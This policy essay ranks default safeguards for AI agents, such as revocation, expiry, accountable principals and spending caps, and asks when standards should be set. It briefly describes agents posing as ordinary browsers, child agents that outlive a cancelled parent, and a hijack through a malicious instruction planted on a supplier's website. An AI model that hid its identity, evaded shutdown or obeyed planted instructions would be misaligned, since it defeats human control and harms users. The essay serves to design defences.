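Some of the market scores rest on *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. It found that 21 had no documented default for telling users or outsiders that they were dealing with AI. Six explicitly presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests cryptographically. Disclosure has the highest market score because of these findings and the risk that agents that identify themselves as AI get blocked. The researchers didn't test the products,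 so some agents may have safeguards that their makers never documented. The index also predates Dots and Muse.

### Why revocation comes first

An operating system can stop a program and everything the program started, because it runs them all. No single system has that control over a personal agent, a travel agent and a booking agent run by three companies. Foster points out that an agent may create child agents that outlive it, each with its own goals and accumulated context, so shutting down the first agent may leave the others running. To stop them all, every service that accepted their credentials has to learn about the cancellation and act on it, which is why the difficulty score is 5.

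The market score is high because buyers rarely test revocation before they need it. The index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop control, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. These controls all work within a single company's product, where stopping an agent should be easiest.

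There is still time to act because few products depend on long chains of agents. Only six of the 30 agents, all business platforms, supported A2A, while 20 supported MCP. More products have added A2A since then, but a new rule for chains would probably break far less today than in five years.

Requiring an accountable principal ranks second, because the victim of an ownerless agent would have nobody to sue. Sellers and hosting companies have little reason to refuse a paying customer, since the harm mostly falls on other people. Regulators only have to preserve the existing identity checks for card and bank payments, so the gap is in stablecoin wallets and rented computers.

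Expiry ranks third mainly because it is easy to improve now. A company that issues credentials can give each one an end date without asking anyone else. Companies have mixed incentives, though, because an expired credential can cause an outage that customers notice at once, while a forgotten one may do no visible damage for years. Expiry also makes failed revocation less dangerous, because a short-lived credential that nobody can renew soon stops working, even if the booking agent never receives notice of the cancellation.

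### Why spending caps come last

A spending cap is the first thing an engineer should add to a shopping agent, because it is simple to build and protects the user immediately. It comes last here because this ranking is for deciding what standards groups and regulators should work on, and spending caps need their attention least. Users notice when money disappears, banks know how to limit spending, and an agent's maker can lower a cap in its next update.

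The market score of 2 may be too low. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI is the lead author of the paper that defined agent infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, he warns that companies might set default spending limits too high or hide the undo function for some actions. A company that earns a commission on purchases has a reason to do so. Raising the score to 4 would double the total to 96, the same as for automatic shutdown.

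Payment reversibility ranks low despite its importance to ordinary shoppers, because card networks and legislatures can still change who bears a loss. Memory export also ranks low, because a bad default mainly wastes users' time.

### If ownerless agents are less dangerous than they look

The most contested score is probably the 5 for harm from agents without an accountable principal. It partly reflects the possibility that such agents will hold assets indefinitely and make later political change harder. Someone who expects courts and legislatures to deal with the problem in time might score the harm at 2. The total would then be 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128, and the accountable-principal requirement would fall from second place to sixth, just behind narrow permissions. Expiry would move up to second and authentication to third.

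At a harm score of 3, the total for accountable principals is 192, which ties with authentication for third place. Readers can therefore rank accountable principals near the top without accepting the long-term argument, as long as they think fraud by untraceable agents would be a moderately serious problem.

Revocation's rank depends less on the long-term argument, because a hijacked agent that nobody can stop could do serious damage within a day. Even with a harm score of 4, revocation would total 320 and rank at least joint first.

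### Why retrofitting is difficult

A high score isn't enough reason for a standards group to act this year. The main argument for acting soon is Foster's warning that it is far harder to add explicit authority, budgets or provenance (a record of where information came from) to systems already in use than to include them in the original design.

Provenance is hard to add later. Suppose an assistant saves facts about its user for five years without recording their sources, and its maker adds a source field in 2031. New entries will have a source, but nobody can reconstruct the sources of most old entries. The assistant can either ignore the old entries and lose much of its information about the user, or keep trusting them and leave active any instructions that an attacker planted in those five years.

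A weak default for authority would probably persist even after a better standard appeared. Suppose airlines have been accepting tokens that don't show which agents passed them on, and a new standard adds that information. An airline that refused the old tokens would turn away customers whose agents hadn't upgraded, so it would probably accept both kinds for years. Attackers could keep using the old kind, as they did with unauthenticated email.

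Delay also has consequences, because until someone deliberately chooses how long credentials last, whoever wrote a popular template decides for everyone who copies it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's architecture acts as a form of regulation, which legislators may never examine.

Foster's own research priorities weaken the case for writing a complete standard now. They list rules for delegating authority and budgets as medium-term work that needs "more fundamental development". Foster also leaves open how authority, budgets, deadlines and revocation rights should carry over when one agent gives work to another. Researchers therefore don't yet know how to fully design the highest-ranked default.

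### Chan's case for monitoring

Chan expects private companies to build most agent infrastructure because the infrastructure makes their products more useful. People will prefer agents they can control, so companies have a reason to offer limited permissions, previews, undo functions and monitoring. Website operators want to admit useful agents and keep out harmful ones, so they and the firms that protect their sites have a reason to build identification systems. Chan points out that private companies did much to spread HTTPS.

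The incentives are weaker for systemic risks, meaning failures that spread across many companies. In Chan's example, a group of businesses all use the same AI company's agent to manage their inventory, and an attacker could hijack all of their agents by placing one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Customers are unlikely to choose an agent because it reduces these risks, so AI companies gain little by building shared monitoring or emergency stops.

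Chan identifies only one task that clearly needs a government, which is giving agents' users access to systems that verify official identity documents. Otherwise governments should mostly monitor. For example, consumer protection agencies could test new agents and cybersecurity agencies could look for weaknesses. If problems appear, governments could convene companies, regulate them or set up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure. Chan accepts that companies don't always respond rationally to incentives, but says governments may lack the technical skill to do better and people may avoid government systems for fear of surveillance.

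This analysis fits the lower half of the ranking well because users benefit directly from spending caps and narrow permissions, so competition should help. It fits the top two defaults less well because much of the benefit of an accountable principal goes to strangers who deal with the agent, and effective revocation requires work from companies that may have no relationship with the user.

Chan's historical examples also show that monitoring helps only if regulators have a way to act on what they find. After the 1987 stock market crash, US regulators standardised circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. The government created a council to watch for risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis. Regulators could act late because they already had authority over exchanges and large banks. A regulator that discovers in 2031 that nobody can stop long chains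 of agents may have no comparable point of control where it could add a way to stop them.

Chan found no sign yet that companies were restricting the movement of data such as communication histories between agent platforms. Since then, the letter on switching agents, which OpenAI and Microsoft backed, has made an exception for conversation histories and memories. This only hints at a problem, but it is what Chan recommends monitoring for.

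### Collingridge's dilemma

The opposite danger is that a standards group fixes a design before anyone understands how people will use it. The best-known statement of this problem is in Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Collingridge, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the effects are clear, society depends on the technology and changing it is expensive.

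Software agents have been standardised before. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes how researchers realised in the late 1990s that agents from different sources would struggle to work together without standard interfaces. One result was the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, set up in 1996, which published a detailed language for messages between agents. It defined many messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent that informed another of a fact was supposed to believe it, but the recipient could not check this. The language was based on a theory of how agents would work that turned out to be wrong, and although researchers used it for years, it never became the basis for everyday commerce.

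That mistake did little harm because few people built on the standard. It could have done much more if a government had mandated the standard. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that some early attempts to regulate online activity went too far, and argues that AI mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. This is a good reason to be patient with payments, where courts and financial regulators can respond to new problems. It is a weaker reason to be patient with revocation across several companies, which no existing regulator clearly oversees.

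*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests trying to predict the futures a technology could lead to, or keeping regulation flexible enough to adapt as understanding improves. Collingridge rejected reliance on prediction and preferred decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong.

Waiting doesn't always reduce control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that controlling a risk takes legal authority and political support as well as technical skill. A scandal can create political support that a warning could not, as the 1987 crash did. But that support doesn't make thousands of incompatible systems easier to change.

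### When is acting early cheaper?

Suppose changing a default costs 1 unit today and *g* units in five years. Let *p* be the chance that the present default will prove bad enough to need changing. Let *q* be the chance that an early fix will itself prove wrong and need replacing at the later price. The expected costs are:

- **Acting now:** 1 + *q* × *g*
- **Waiting:** *p* × *g*

Acting now is cheaper if *g* is greater than 1 / (*p* − *q*). For example, if the present default has a 60% chance of needing replacement (*p* = 0.6) and the early fix has a 20% chance of being wrong (*q* = 0.2), acting now is cheaper if the cost of change grows by a factor (*g*) of more than 2.5. If the early fix has a 50% chance of being wrong, the cost has to grow more than tenfold. If the early fix is at least as likely to be wrong as the present default, waiting is always cheaper.

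These formulas leave out the harm people suffer during the wait, which counts in favour of acting. Even so, the formulas show that Foster and Collingridge would have to argue about *g*, the main subject of Foster's warning, and *q*, the subject of Collingridge's.

The two values can differ between parts of a single default. A standards group can be fairly sure that every delegated credential will need an end date, a link to the permission it came from and a way to check whether someone has cancelled that permission. It has much less reason to be confident about a universal language for describing what an agent may do. Requiring the first three features now and leaving the language until later would avoid most of the retrofitting problem, with a fairly small risk of choosing wrongly.

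### What evidence should change the timing?

A documented case of sub-agents that kept running after someone cancelled their parent agent's authority would strongly favour acting now. So would repeated counts of open MCP servers, using the same method, that showed no fall in the share holding private data. A growing number of incompatible formats for spending limits and permissions would also be a warning, because each new format adds integrations that somebody would later have to rebuild.

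The case for waiting would be stronger if protocols were still changing every few weeks, as the Personal Agent Protocol was in autumn 2026, or if very few working chains crossed company boundaries. If companies fixed dangerous settings within months of learning about them, without regulatory pressure, that would support Chan's confidence in private incentives.

It is still unclear which standards groups will make the important decisions. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes new working groups and specifications appearing almost weekly. Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium overlaps less than Flanagan had expected, which suggests that the two bodies are dividing the work rather than competing for it. That leaves plenty of room for influence, but a small organisation can't attend every meeting and may pick the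 wrong one.

### Matching tools to defaults

| Tool | Who can use it | Defaults it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Specification requirements | Standards groups | Revocation, expiry |
| Safer templates | Makers of SDKs and frameworks, hosting companies | Authentication, permission scope, expiry |
| Conformance tests | Standards groups, independent testers | Revocation, automatic shutdown |
| Purchasing rules | Governments and large companies | Memory export, automatic shutdown, permission scope |
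| Liability | Courts, legislatures, card networks | Payment reversibility, spending caps |
| Regulation | Legislatures and regulators | Accountable principals, disclosure |

**Specification requirements** work best for information that several companies have to exchange. For revocation, a specification could require every service to refuse a credential once the user cancels the original permission. Foster recommends putting such rules in small, trusted programs around the agent, because nobody can check every plan an AI model might produce. But developers can ignore a specification, as browser makers did with the 1997 rule on third-party cookies. A requirement also achieves little if it applies only to people who opted into the feature.

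**Safer templates** reach developers who never read specifications, and they don't require a law or a vote. They do nothing for servers that nobody updates. They also fail if the safe setting is inconvenient, because developers on a deadline will copy in a line of code that turns it off.

**Conformance tests** check whether a safeguard works in practice. A tester could set up a chain of three agents, cancel the user's permission, and measure how many minutes a shop keeps accepting orders from the last agent. Buyers would learn more from that published figure than from a statement that the product supports revocation. But companies may design their products just to pass the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only while a test was running. There is also little agreement on what to test. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian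 summit, notes that no agreed international standards exist for evaluating the safety of agentic systems before deployment.

**Purchasing rules** can change a product quickly when the buyer is large. A hospital group could refuse any agent whose memory it can't export or whose permissions never expire. Buyers also need to check which duties the contract passes to them. The index found that business platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with AI. Purchasing rules fail when buyers grant themselves exceptions, as US agencies did when they kept buying TCP/IP equipment instead of OSI. The rules may not help consumers if the supplier offers the safer settings only to business customers.

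**Liability** leaves companies free to choose how to prevent a loss, so it carries less risk of locking in a poor design. It works well where the loss is easy to measure, as with a mistaken purchase. But companies respond only if they expect to pay, and *G7 France* calls responsibility among developers, deployers and operators "deeply contested". Liability also can't replace the requirement for an accountable principal, because a court needs someone to hold liable.

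**Regulation** can make companies protect people who aren't their customers. It stays useful longer if it avoids technical detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined and defines an AI system broadly, so that legislators don't have to revise the Act whenever designs change. But according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and a general shopping agent probably doesn't count as one. The EU has also postponed those obligations until at least December 2027.

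The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a company could satisfy the letter of this rule but defeat its purpose by sending every agent action to a human reviewer. The reviewer would soon be approving actions without reading them. A rule that names the actions needing review, such as irreversible payments, would be harder to satisfy with meaningless approvals.

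### Review dates and version negotiation

A standards group can make an early choice less risky by making it easy to replace. In the earlier calculation, suppose the present default has a 60% chance of needing replacement, an early fix has a 50% chance of being wrong, and a change takes ten times as much effort later as now. Acting now and waiting would both take 6 units of effort on average. If the group designs the fix so that replacing it later takes 3 units instead of 10, acting now would take an average of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 units.

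Setting a review date is one way to keep a default easy to replace. The group could introduce a one-hour limit on payment credentials and commit to reviewing it after eighteen months, using figures on failed renewals and stolen credentials. Developers would know from the start that the limit might change, so they would be less likely to hard-code it.

Reviews often turn into automatic renewals. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then kept extending some of them until 2020. A review date therefore needs a default outcome in case the review never happens. It is sensible to keep a safety requirement in force, since otherwise an opponent could remove it by delaying the review. If a rule gives one organisation control over admission, it is safer to let that power lapse.

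Version negotiation, in which two sides settle on the newest version both support, would let a shop adopt a better revocation format without cutting off every older agent. But an attacker who can alter the messages might hide the new version and force both sides to use the older, weaker one. TLS 1.3 guards against this by having both sides check cryptographically that no one has changed the negotiation.

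That protection doesn't help when the agent falsely claims to support only the old version. The service has to set a minimum version and raise it on an announced date, which is easier if the operators of large traffic filters or payment networks agree on a shared minimum.
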